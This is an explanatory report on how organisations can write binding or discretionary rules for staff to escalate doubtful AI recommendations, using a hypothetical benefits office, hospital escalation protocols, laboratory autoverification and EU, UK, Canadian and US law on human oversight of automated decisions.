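# Escalating Doubtful AI Decisions at Work: Binding Procedures and General Permission

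## What an escalation rule contains, and when it binds

Escalation means passing a case to another person or body with more authority, expertise or time before the decision takes effect. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend or make decisions need some rule for escalation, because some outputs are wrong and the first member of staff to see an output is often not the best person to settle the matter. A binding procedure obliges staff to escalate every case that meets a stated condition. Discretionary escalation is a general permission to escalate when staff think fit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI, similarly distinguishes interventions that policy fixes in advance from those that people decide on at the time, using their professional expertise.

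Much of the best evidence on escalation rules comes from hospitals and other safety-critical workplaces, where the trigger for escalating is usually a vital sign or an alarm rather than an AI output. Findings from a hospital ward may or may not apply in an office where people check software.

### One case, from output to reviewer

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system recommends whether to pay or refuse 1,000 claims a day, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. Twenty caseworkers handle 50 cases each, and a senior panel above them can review 60 cases a day.

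A caseworker opens a claim from a part-time cook. The AI output recommends refusal because the cook's income is over the limit, but the payslips on file show one unusually large payment in March, which could be a pay rise or arrears. If the caseworker accepts the recommendation, a refusal letter goes out. She can also override it, which means departing from the AI output, and pay the claim on her own authority. Or she can escalate the case to the panel, which then becomes the receiving reviewer, the person or panel to whom a case goes. She can also combine override and escalation by drafting a decision to pay and sending it up for confirmation. If the cook appeals three weeks after a refusal, that is not escalation in the sense used here, because the decision has already taken effect.

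### The five parts of a rule

A complete rule specifies the trigger (the condition that starts an escalation), what staff must or may then do, the recipient, the deadline, and what happens to the decision in the meantime.

British hospitals use a fairly complete escalation rule that doesn't involve AI. The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2, adds up points for a patient's vital signs. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020), if a patient has a new score of 7 or more, the nurse urgently informs a clinician competent in acute illness, who should assess the patient within 30 minutes. Until then, staff check the patient every half hour. If the patient does not improve, a senior clinician should review the case within 60 minutes. Staff also record when they escalated, when someone responded, and that person's grade, so that anyone can reconstruct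 the sequence later.

Workplace AI policies can specify much less. Underwood and Beech (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, written for the Doncaster and Bassetlaw hospital trust, tell employees to report "any concerns or issues" with AI systems to the information governance team. That instruction has a loose trigger, an action and a recipient, but it sets no deadline and does not specify what happens to the patient's case in the meantime. A data-protection team can investigate a faulty product but is poorly placed to decide what a scan shows. The policy separately requires an agreed process for flagging concerns about outputs, so whoever agrees that process is left to supply the missing parts.

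The named recipient also needs the authority and ability to act. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, an escalation with no named owner cannot produce a decision that someone is accountable for, and owners need the authority to stop or revise the action before they are held accountable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The reviewer who receives an escalation needs all four as much as the caseworker does.

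A caseworker may also doubt an output even when the system gives it a high confidence score, its estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers this case in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). One item is a formal way of resolving such disagreements, with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management.

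An escalation rule needs a deadline for staff to pass the case on and another for the reviewer to answer it. It is easy to include one and forget the other. NEWS2 sets both. If a rule sets only the deadline for staff, the cook's claim can stay in the panel's queue indefinitely without anyone breaking the rule.

That makes it important to settle what happens to a decision while it is under review. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments. One measure it recommends is to deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable. This suits deletions and bank transfers, where doing nothing usually leaves matters as they were. It suits the benefits office badly, because withholding money from the cook while the panel deliberates is already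 a decision of a kind, and possibly the harmful one. The office could pay provisionally and recover the money later, or hold the claim for at most two days. Either might be defensible, but if the rule doesn't specify which, the choice falls to whoever has the file.

### Compulsory actions and observable triggers

The word "binding" runs two questions together. One is whether the action is compulsory once the trigger occurs. The other is whether the trigger is observable, meaning that a third party could check afterwards whether it occurred. The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations. The benefits office might write them like this:

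| | Observable trigger | Trigger known only to the member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory action** | "Escalate every recommendation with a confidence score below 70%." | "Escalate whenever you are unsure." |
| **Optional action** | "You may escalate any recommendation with a confidence score below 70%." | "You may escalate whenever you think fit." |

Real rules exist in all four boxes, though not all of them concern AI. The Home Office's *Levels of decision making (accessible)* (2024), which sets out who may decide applications for British nationality, is a good model from ordinary casework of a compulsory action with an observable trigger. An administrative officer may waive an applicant's excess absences from the country up to 730 days. Above 730 days the decision belongs to an executive officer, and above 900 days to a senior caseworker. Anyone with the file can count the days.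 Above the 730-day limit, the administrative officer has a duty to pass the case on and no authority to decide it. IMDA recommends the same type of checkpoint for AI agents, with human approval required before irreversible actions such as payments and for outliers such as a delivery route twice as long as the median.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), which also does not involve AI, sets an observable trigger for an optional action. At a total score of 1 to 4, the nurse decides whether the patient needs closer monitoring or a higher level of care. At 5, the nurse must inform the medical team immediately. An auditor who finds a score of 4 and no call to a doctor has not found a breach, because the rule did not require a call.

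Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act is a well-known example of an optional action with no observable trigger. It concerns a human overseer's ability to decide "in any particular situation" not to use a high-risk system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is strictly a power to override, not to escalate, but it is similar in that the overseer needs no stated condition to use it and breaks no rule by leaving it unused. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces the provision in a compliance checklist, which includes a question about which situations would make an override appropriate. An organisation that answered this question in enough detail would have begun to write observable triggers.

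The remaining case is a compulsory action triggered by a state of mind, such as doubt. Great Yarmouth Borough Council's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) large language models*, a draft policy dated August 2025, contains several examples. A user with "any doubt" about whether information is confidential should not use the tool until they have discussed it with one of two designated officers. Doubts about whether the tool is appropriate go to the user's manager or the legal team. If the doubt is about accuracy, the user should not use the tool, and there is no escalation. Failure to comply may lead to disciplinary action.

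### "You must escalate if unsure"

The council would struggle to discipline anyone for ignoring a doubt. Suppose the caseworker accepts the recommendation to refuse the cook, and the payment in March turns out to be arrears. Her manager asks why she did not escalate, and she answers that she was not unsure. Even if she is lying, nothing on the file proves it. The rule required her to escalate if she was unsure, but only she knows whether she was, so in effect she had discretion. Likewise, a caseworker who escalates thirty cases a day can say she doubted each one, and nobody can show otherwise.

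The manager might reply that any competent caseworker would have been unsure about that payslip. That may be true, but "Escalate when a competent caseworker would have doubts" is a different rule. People can at least use the case file to argue about whether that rule was followed, although by then they will know how the case turned out, which tends to make the warning signs look clearer than they were.

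The word "must" may still be useful if it gives a nervous new recruit a justification for disturbing a senior colleague. Finding out whether it has that effect would require observing how people behave, because the wording of the rule can't settle it.

Observability is also a matter of degree. The Home Office table lists two kinds of case for escalation: those in which an applicant's mental capacity "is in doubt" and those in which the decision is likely to attract press attention. An auditor could make a reasonable argument from a doctor's letter or a journalist's enquiry on the file that a case met one of these conditions, but she could not prove it as she could a condition that depends on counting days.

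Better drafting can sometimes make a felt trigger more observable. For example, new confusion is a danger sign in a sick patient, but nurses find it hard to judge in someone they have never met. The Royal College of Physicians gives staff a single question they can ask colleagues or relatives: is the patient more confused than usual? If the answer remains unclear, staff assume the confusion is new until someone confirms otherwise. The benefits office could similarly require caseworkers to record, for every claim, whether the payslips support the income figure in the AI output, and to escalate if they answer "cannot tell". A third party could then check the answer against the payslips, but could not check whether the caseworker had looked at them before answering.

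### Missed and needless escalations

Every escalation rule trades missed escalations, where nobody escalates a wrong output, against needless ones, where somebody escalates a correct output. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to warrant stepping in. The threshold is how strong that evidence must be, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. If the benefits office raises its cut-off from a confidence score of 70% to 80%, the panel will receive at least as many of the 50 wrong outputs as before, and more of the 950 correct ones. To reduce both errors, the office needs a trigger that better separates wrong outputs from correct ones. Where the trigger is felt doubt, each of the twenty caseworkers has their own threshold, which may change during the day.

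The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *M* the harm of a missed escalation and *N* the harm of a needless one. Escalating is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N* / (*M* + *N*). If wrongly refusing a claimant is nine times as bad as wasting the panel's time, the office should escalate any case with more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. This assumes that the panel corrects the errors it receives and has room for the cases. The second assumption is often the weaker one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a percentage is not an operating policy without the expected number of human cases. In this office, a rule to escalate the least confident tenth would send 100 cases a day to a panel that can review 60.

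An escalation can be needless even if the caseworker had good grounds for a doubt that proved wrong. The definition also counts an escalation as missed when she spots a wrong output and correctly overrides it herself. The claimant still gets the right result, so an office that tracks its misses should count these cases separately.

An escalation can be missed without anyone breaking the rule. If the rule requires escalation when the confidence score is below 70%, a wrong output with a score of 92% will pass even though everyone complied. When the trigger is observable, an auditor can tell whether the rule didn't cover a case or someone ignored it. But if the trigger is the caseworker's own doubt, the file looks the same whether the caseworker noticed nothing or noticed a problem and kept quiet. A caseworker who noticed nothing may need better information, while one who kept quiet may need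 a more approachable panel.

### Automation bias and workload pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss problems the system failed to flag. The idea came from research on cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, which applies it to administrative decisions, cites Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers both forms. A caseworker shows the first if she refuses the cook because the screen recommends refusal, and the second if she never opens the payslips because no warning appeared beside them. In both cases she feels no doubt, so a rule that requires escalation only when she has doubts does not apply.

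Workload pressure is the push to decide faster when people have more cases than they have time to check. In design workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Targets can also create this pressure, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. The EDPS checklist includes realistic timeframes for review and a maximum workload for each shift. Unlike automation bias, workload pressure can stop a caseworker from escalating a problem they have noticed, because accepting an output is usually quicker than writing down why it looks wrong. It also affects the reviewers who receive referrals. A panel with too many of them may develop alert fatigue, a declining response to warnings or prompts because most of them prove unimportant, and then check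 the cook's file as hastily as the caseworker did.

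## What law and official guidance require

An organisation's escalation rule must comply with the law, but the law contains little about escalation. Legislators have mostly given staff a power to intervene and required organisations to take steps such as appointing competent people or making sure a human takes part in the decision. The few provisions that require a second person to check a particular case concern systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A benefits office that wants a binding procedure for doubtful outputs will therefore have to write most of it itself.

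### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act governs human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It applies primarily to providers, the companies that develop these systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in a form that enables its human overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

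All five, like the power to override, are abilities and not duties. A provider could be in breach for selling a system without them, but a caseworker would not be in breach for leaving them unused. Awareness of automation bias also gives her no specific condition to act on, because she can know that people over-rely on software without knowing which of today's 50 recommendations to distrust.

Recital 73 of the Act comes closer to an escalation rule, although recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, are not binding by themselves. The recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". To follow its guidance on when to intervene, a provider would have to list some conditions, which are a large part of an escalation rule, but the recital leaves the choice of conditions open.

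Article 14(5) is much firmer. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The deployer therefore cannot act while the second check is pending, or afterwards if the second person disagrees with the first. An auditor can check for the two confirmations.

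This is still not quite escalation, because the requirement covers every match, doubtful or not, and the second person needs no more authority, expertise or time than the first. Recital 73 even allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. A wide exception also removes the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

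The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff. The provider's instructions could include a binding procedure. If the provider of the benefits software specified a second review for every recommendation with a confidence score below 70%, the office would have to arrange one. But the provider would first have to choose to write that instruction, and it may be reluctant to tell customers how often its product needs a second review.

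Article 26(5) requires a deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and to suspend use. The duty belongs to the organisation and concerns the system as a whole, so one misread payslip would be unlikely to trigger it. But if the software treated all arrears as pay rises, the office might have to suspend it. The office would probably discover the pattern only if caseworkers' separate doubts reached someone who could compare them, and Article 26 doesn't describe how those doubts should be passed on inside the organisation.

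The most complete escalation rule in these articles applies to the police. Under Article 26(10), a force that uses AI to search recorded material for a particular suspect by face or other biometric data must request authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding. It must ask beforehand or within 48 hours, so the search may already be finished when it asks. If authorisation is refused, the force must stop the search and delete the linked personal data. The rule exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. It has a trigger, an action, a recipient with more authority, a deadline and a consequence, but the trigger is the use of the system, whether or not an officer doubts the result.

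None of these provisions applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless someone substantially changes them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European benefits office that bought its software this year might therefore have more than three years before Article 14 applied to it.

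### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

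Whether Article 22 applies then depends largely on what "solely" means. In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". If a caseworker clicks "accept" 50 times without opening a file, the office's decisions still fall under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that staff almost always follow might count as the decision.

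The sanctions can be large. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that suspended, and sometimes permanently closed, drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings. The fine also covered a failure to inform drivers properly. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, and that no human had properly done so. Article 22 gives an organisation reason to have a person review the output, but it does not require that person to escalate doubtful cases.

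British law used to contain the same restriction. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, have permitted most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". People affected must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. They can normally use these rights only after the decision has taken effect.

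The safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, and the ICO has drafted criteria for deciding that. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
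- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, because ad hoc spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

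These criteria describe a power, and the ICO does not add a duty to escalate, but the criteria do limit what an escalation rule can achieve. Suppose the benefits office sends every recommendation with a confidence score below 70% to the panel and issues the rest without anyone reading them. On the ICO's reading, the rest are solely automated decisions, however well the office chose its threshold. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so the office would owe the safeguards to claimants refused without review. In the EU, it would also need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. An organisation that wants to say a human decided each case still needs someone to review the cases that are not escalated.

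An office might allow caseworkers to accept or escalate a recommendation, but never to override it. A caseworker would then have influence over the outcome, but it is doubtful whether she would have "authority to alter the decision". The panel can provide that authority for the cases she escalates, but the criteria do not make clear whether access to somebody with authority is enough for the cases she accepts. An office could avoid the problem by allowing her to override recommendations and also requiring her to escalate certain cases.

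This guidance is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 and listed the final version for "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, described the guidance as "forthcoming". The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), so its criteria could later gain more legal weight.

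### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires a human decision-maker for some federal systems. Before launch, a department assigns its system one of four impact levels, based on how serious and lasting the effects of its decisions could be. A human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. This requirement is compulsory and has an observable trigger, but the trigger is the type of system, so a department could comply in full and still have no rule about what an official should do when an output looks wrong.

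In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies using "high-impact" AI to ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, train the people who operate the system, and give affected individuals access to human review and appeal where appropriate. These duties fall on the agency, which decides who may intervene and when. The memorandum does not require individual officials to escalate doubtful cases.

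### What organisations should provide

If the law leaves the details to organisations, staff depend on what their employer writes down. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight that expressly offers no legal interpretation, rejects the assumption that operators know what to do. The EDPS writes that many organisations introduce automated systems without clear protocols on when a human should step in, and that staff may not even know whether they are allowed to challenge an output.

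The paper's Polish example shows that the power to override a system can have little effect on its own. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers formally had the authority to override the category, much the same power as Article 14(4)(d) describes. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

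The EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers enough time, protect them from reprisals when they override the system, and train them on real examples of its failures. Training should also cover which kind of error matters more. A bank may worry about blocking legitimate payments, while a hospital screening for breast cancer will worry more about missing a tumour. Organisations need the same weighing of *M* against *N* to set a sensible threshold for escalation; without it, each caseworker has to guess the threshold. Where a task has no clear right answer, staff need criteria for a good decision.

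For critical decisions, the EDPS recommends the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the first. In the sequential version, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, the two decide independently, so neither decision influences the other. Most escalation is sequential, so a panel that reads "caseworker recommends refusal" at the top of the cook's file loses some of that independence. Both versions depend on the second person having time to examine the case.

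The paper expresses more doubt about relying on the system to hand over difficult cases. Ideally, a welfare system should alert a human when income records conflict with what the claimant declared, which is close to the cook's situation. But software can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built a way for it to refer the case to a person. Checking a sample of decisions is limited for a different reason, because reviewers see the sampled cases only after the decisions have taken effect and nobody checks the rest.

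These measures would help staff under a binding procedure as much as under a general permission, and the EDPS does not rank the two.

There is little recent evidence on what organisations do. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising it. The regulator did the work itself, so no software vendor stood to gain from the result, but 30 employers are too few to estimate a rate for the economy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) likewise refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Both findings concern whether a human took a real part in the decision, and neither shows how many organisations have a written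 escalation rule or how many of those rules are binding.

### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong party

Some critics think that better drafting would not fix the problem. Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the policies legitimise flawed systems by letting an agency buy a bad algorithm, assign a person to oversee it and call the arrangement safe. Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before deployment, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval.

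An escalation rule is a form of human oversight, so the argument applies to it. If the twenty caseworkers rarely recognise a wrong recommendation, the office's procedure will catch few errors, even though it will look reassuring in a procurement document.

The EDPS largely agrees. It warns in its paper that relying on human operators as the last safeguard "risks legitimizing defective and controversial systems", and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. Its evidence includes a European Commission experiment in which 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. It also cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claimants' reported income. The scheme did not use AI in the current sense. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices,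 but many processed them without a proper review because management targets rewarded volume.

Proving that oversight works is harder than writing a policy for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist can establish that the benefits office has an override function and a named panel. To satisfy Green, the office would need a test more like one the EDPS describes in X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and records whether the operator spots them. The office could plant known errors among the day's recommendations and count how many reach the panel.

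Madeleine Elish objects that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, even though the operator may have had little control over it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The EDPS paper draws on this idea and recommends that organisations investigate the whole chain of causes after an error, including whether staff had too many alerts and whether procedures specified when to act. It gives the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona with more than one cause, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme. US investigators found that her distraction had impaired her response, and also that Uber's design had done too little to keep her attention on the road.

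The danger seems greatest where a rule makes staff responsible for escalating doubtful decisions without telling them how to recognise one. If the cook wrongly loses her benefit under a general permission, a manager can point out that the caseworker was free to escalate. A rule that says "You must escalate if unsure" is worse for the caseworker, because it adds a possible breach without explaining what to look for. If the rule sets a confidence cut-off, a wrong output that scored above it can be traced to whoever chose the cut-off. Even then, staff will break the rule if it requires more escalations than they have time to write up.

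The usual reply to Green is that proof before deployment concerns the system's overall performance, whereas a claimant needs a correct decision in their own case. The benefits software might pass a demanding evaluation, and even do better than the caseworkers did without it, but the evaluation could not identify the day's 50 wrong recommendations, so someone would still have to check the cook's payslips. An appeal would help only if she made one, and by then she might have gone weeks without money. Despite agreeing with Green, the EDPS treats the period before an output takes effect as critical for preventing harm, because a person can still intervene.

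That reply shows that the individual case needs a check, but not that a tired caseworker with 50 files provides one. Green's proposal already allows human oversight that is supported by evidence, so the disagreement is only about whether an untested escalation rule should count in favour of deploying a system. Green's argument is stronger on this point. Before the office uses its rule to justify the software, it ought to know roughly how many of the 50 errors its caseworkers catch.

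## The case for binding triggers

Suppose the benefits office plants known errors among its recommendations and caseworkers catch a third of them. More freedom to escalate would not help with the other two-thirds, because the caseworkers noticed nothing wrong. People who favour binding procedures therefore want caseworkers to be required to send a case to the panel whenever there is an observable trigger, such as a missing payslip, whatever they think of the case. They add that such a trigger makes asking for help less embarrassing, makes staff less likely to skip escalation to meet productivity targets, and lets an auditor check whether staff complied.

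Research on AI offers few worked examples of binding triggers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, recommends deciding in advance which classes of output, confidence thresholds and kinds of failure send a case to a human, and how fast that person should respond. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists as open questions when people should intervene and who should review which cases. Fuller examples come from rules used in nuclear sites, hospital laboratories, surgical wards and cockpits. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, although two of them deal with automated outputs.

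### When nobody feels doubt

In American teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in training) look after patients on behalf of an attending surgeon, the senior doctor responsible, who is often elsewhere. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) examined 80 critical events. In 61 of them, the residents thought that safe care did not require contacting the attending. They made no contact in 26 of the 80. They discussed the other 54 with an attending, and the discussion changed the patient's care in 18 of those.

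In three-quarters of the serious events in the study, the resident saw no need to call. A rule that relied on the resident's judgment would not have required a call in any of them. The study doesn't show how many of the calls that residents thought unnecessary led to changes, because all 18 changes could have come from the 19 events in which residents thought contact was necessary.

The four hospitals responded with a list of events after which residents must call the attending. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* gives triggers that include admission, discharge, a visit to the emergency department, transfer into or out of intensive care, cardiac arrest, a new abnormal heart rhythm, unstable circulation and an unplanned breathing tube. Others are major wound complications, significant neurological changes, unplanned blood transfusions, invasive procedures,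 and treatment errors that need correcting. An auditor could check most of these against the patient's notes without asking whether the resident was worried. A similar list from the University of California, San Francisco, *When to Notify An Attending*, includes "Death (even if expected)", which a resident may have no doubts about.

Hospital laboratories go further, because staff don't have to notice the trigger. Software releases routine blood results automatically and holds any that break a rule for a person to check. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes such a system at a Turkish university hospital. One rule holds a result if potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium is below 8 mg/dL. This combination suggests that an additive from another collection tube has contaminated the sample, though someone who saw only the potassium might think the patient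 was dangerously ill. All the rules run at once, and a result that breaks any of them goes to a specialist with the name of the rule it broke.

The software released 71% of results without human review. The laboratory handles about 270,000 tests a month, so reviewing the other 29% is still a lot of work. The example supports using observable triggers, but because software applies the rules, it does not show that busy people would apply them as reliably.

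### Asking for help without looking weak

A resident who feels doubt may keep quiet about it. In *A Better Safety Net for Young Doctors* (Landro, 2016), the surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the Harvard research, said that residents were reluctant to appear weak or be reprimanded for incompetence. The same research group had earlier reviewed 60 malpractice cases in which poor communication harmed a patient. MDedge reports that a difference in status between the two people contributed to 74% of the communication breakdowns. These cases all ended in harm and a legal claim, so the share may be lower in ordinary work.

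When a hospital lists the situations that require a call, a resident who phones a senior surgeon at three in the morning is following policy and doesn't have to admit that the case is beyond her ability. One chief resident told Landro that junior colleagues had learned from the pocket card, which lists 15 situations, that "in fact you must call for help". Joshua Jolissaint, then a new surgical resident, wrote in his hospital's newsletter, BWH Clinical & Research News (2016), that the policy removed an "artificial barrier" between residents and attendings.

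The card also changes what the senior person expects. Gawande said that the chiefs of surgery asked attendings to take these calls and "not bite anybody's head off". CRICO, the hospitals' malpractice insurer, shortens the message in its *Surgery Algorithm* to "if you have to check the card, call the attending." This settles borderline cases, because needing to check the card is itself a reason to call.

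After the hospitals introduced the guidelines, the share of critical events that went unreported fell from 33% to 2%, but the chiefs had changed the instructions to senior surgeons at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. Jolissaint's own story presents a similar difficulty. When a scan suggested that a patient might have a perforated organ and his chief resident was briefly unavailable, he paged the attending directly. It was a false alarm, and he had no qualms about calling. But the chief resident had already told him to feel comfortable doing so, and a general permission could have included the same encouragement.

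The "stop when unsure" rule in the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) tells workers who are uncertain how to proceed to stop and get help before carrying on. This makes stopping part of the job, which removes some of the embarrassment and is useful at a nuclear site where a colleague may be waiting for the work to finish. But the trigger is still a state of mind, so the worker has to declare herself unsure. *Human Performance Tool Spotlight*, a practitioner's blog post, objects that "unsure" sounds as if she lacks training or knowledge. It suggests stopping whenever the work is outside its procedure, parameters or process. "The gauge is out of range" is easier to report than "I don't know what I'm doing", and a supervisor can check the reading against its permitted range.

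### Productivity targets and audits

A caseworker with 50 files and an eight-hour day has less than ten minutes for each. If an escalation takes ten minutes to write up, she completes about one fewer file. Under a general permission, she chooses to spend that time, and her manager can ask why her numbers are down. Under a binding procedure, she can answer that the escalation was required. The manager can also estimate the time needed in advance by counting how many past files met the condition for escalation. If 40 claims a day meet it, each of the twenty caseworkers will have about two compulsory escalations, and a realistic target is 48 files. A manager who leaves the target at 50 has issued two incompatible instructions and is clearly responsible for the conflict.

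This protection depends on the manager lowering the target, and staff under enough pressure can break a binding rule too. Laboratories reduce this risk by making the stop automatic. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, which concerns a laboratory with about 1,100 samples to analyse, notes that checking a long queue of results by hand can cause fatigue and lead to errors. Under the procedure in Beaumont Laboratory's *Autoverification* (2019), a failed rule stops the release of a result until a technologist reviews it. A tired technologist can't release the result by overlooking it, but could still approve it after a glance.

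*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring how often people approve an output without opening the available evidence. The benefits office could measure how often people approve an output without opening the payslips.

An observable trigger also lets an organisation find out whether the rule needs changing. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, examined the results that their software held back at a Beijing hospital and found that the permitted ranges for three hormones were too narrow, causing unnecessary holds. After they widened the ranges and made other adjustments, the share of specimens that passed automatically rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. If caseworkers escalate when they feel doubtful, the office can see that too many correct outputs reach the panel, but it has no limit to adjust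 and can only ask caseworkers to worry less.

### Kinds of trigger

A condition can be observable in several ways. The benefits office might use any of these:

| Kind of trigger | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Type of case | "Escalate every recommendation to stop a benefit that is already in payment." |
| Numerical threshold | "Escalate if any payslip is more than 25% above the average of the others." |
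| Disagreement between two assessments | "Work out the claimant's income before opening the AI output. Escalate if the two figures differ by more than 5%." |
| Missing or conflicting data | "Escalate if any month's payslip is missing, or if the employer's name differs from the claim form." |
| Random sampling | "Escalate one recommendation in every 50, which the software picks at random." |

A trigger based on the type of case is the easiest to apply and the crudest. It escalates every case of that type, including those the AI decided correctly, so it suits cases in which a mistake would be especially harmful. For example, laboratories may exclude newborns from automatic release, according to *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), which sets out guidance for Croatian laboratories.

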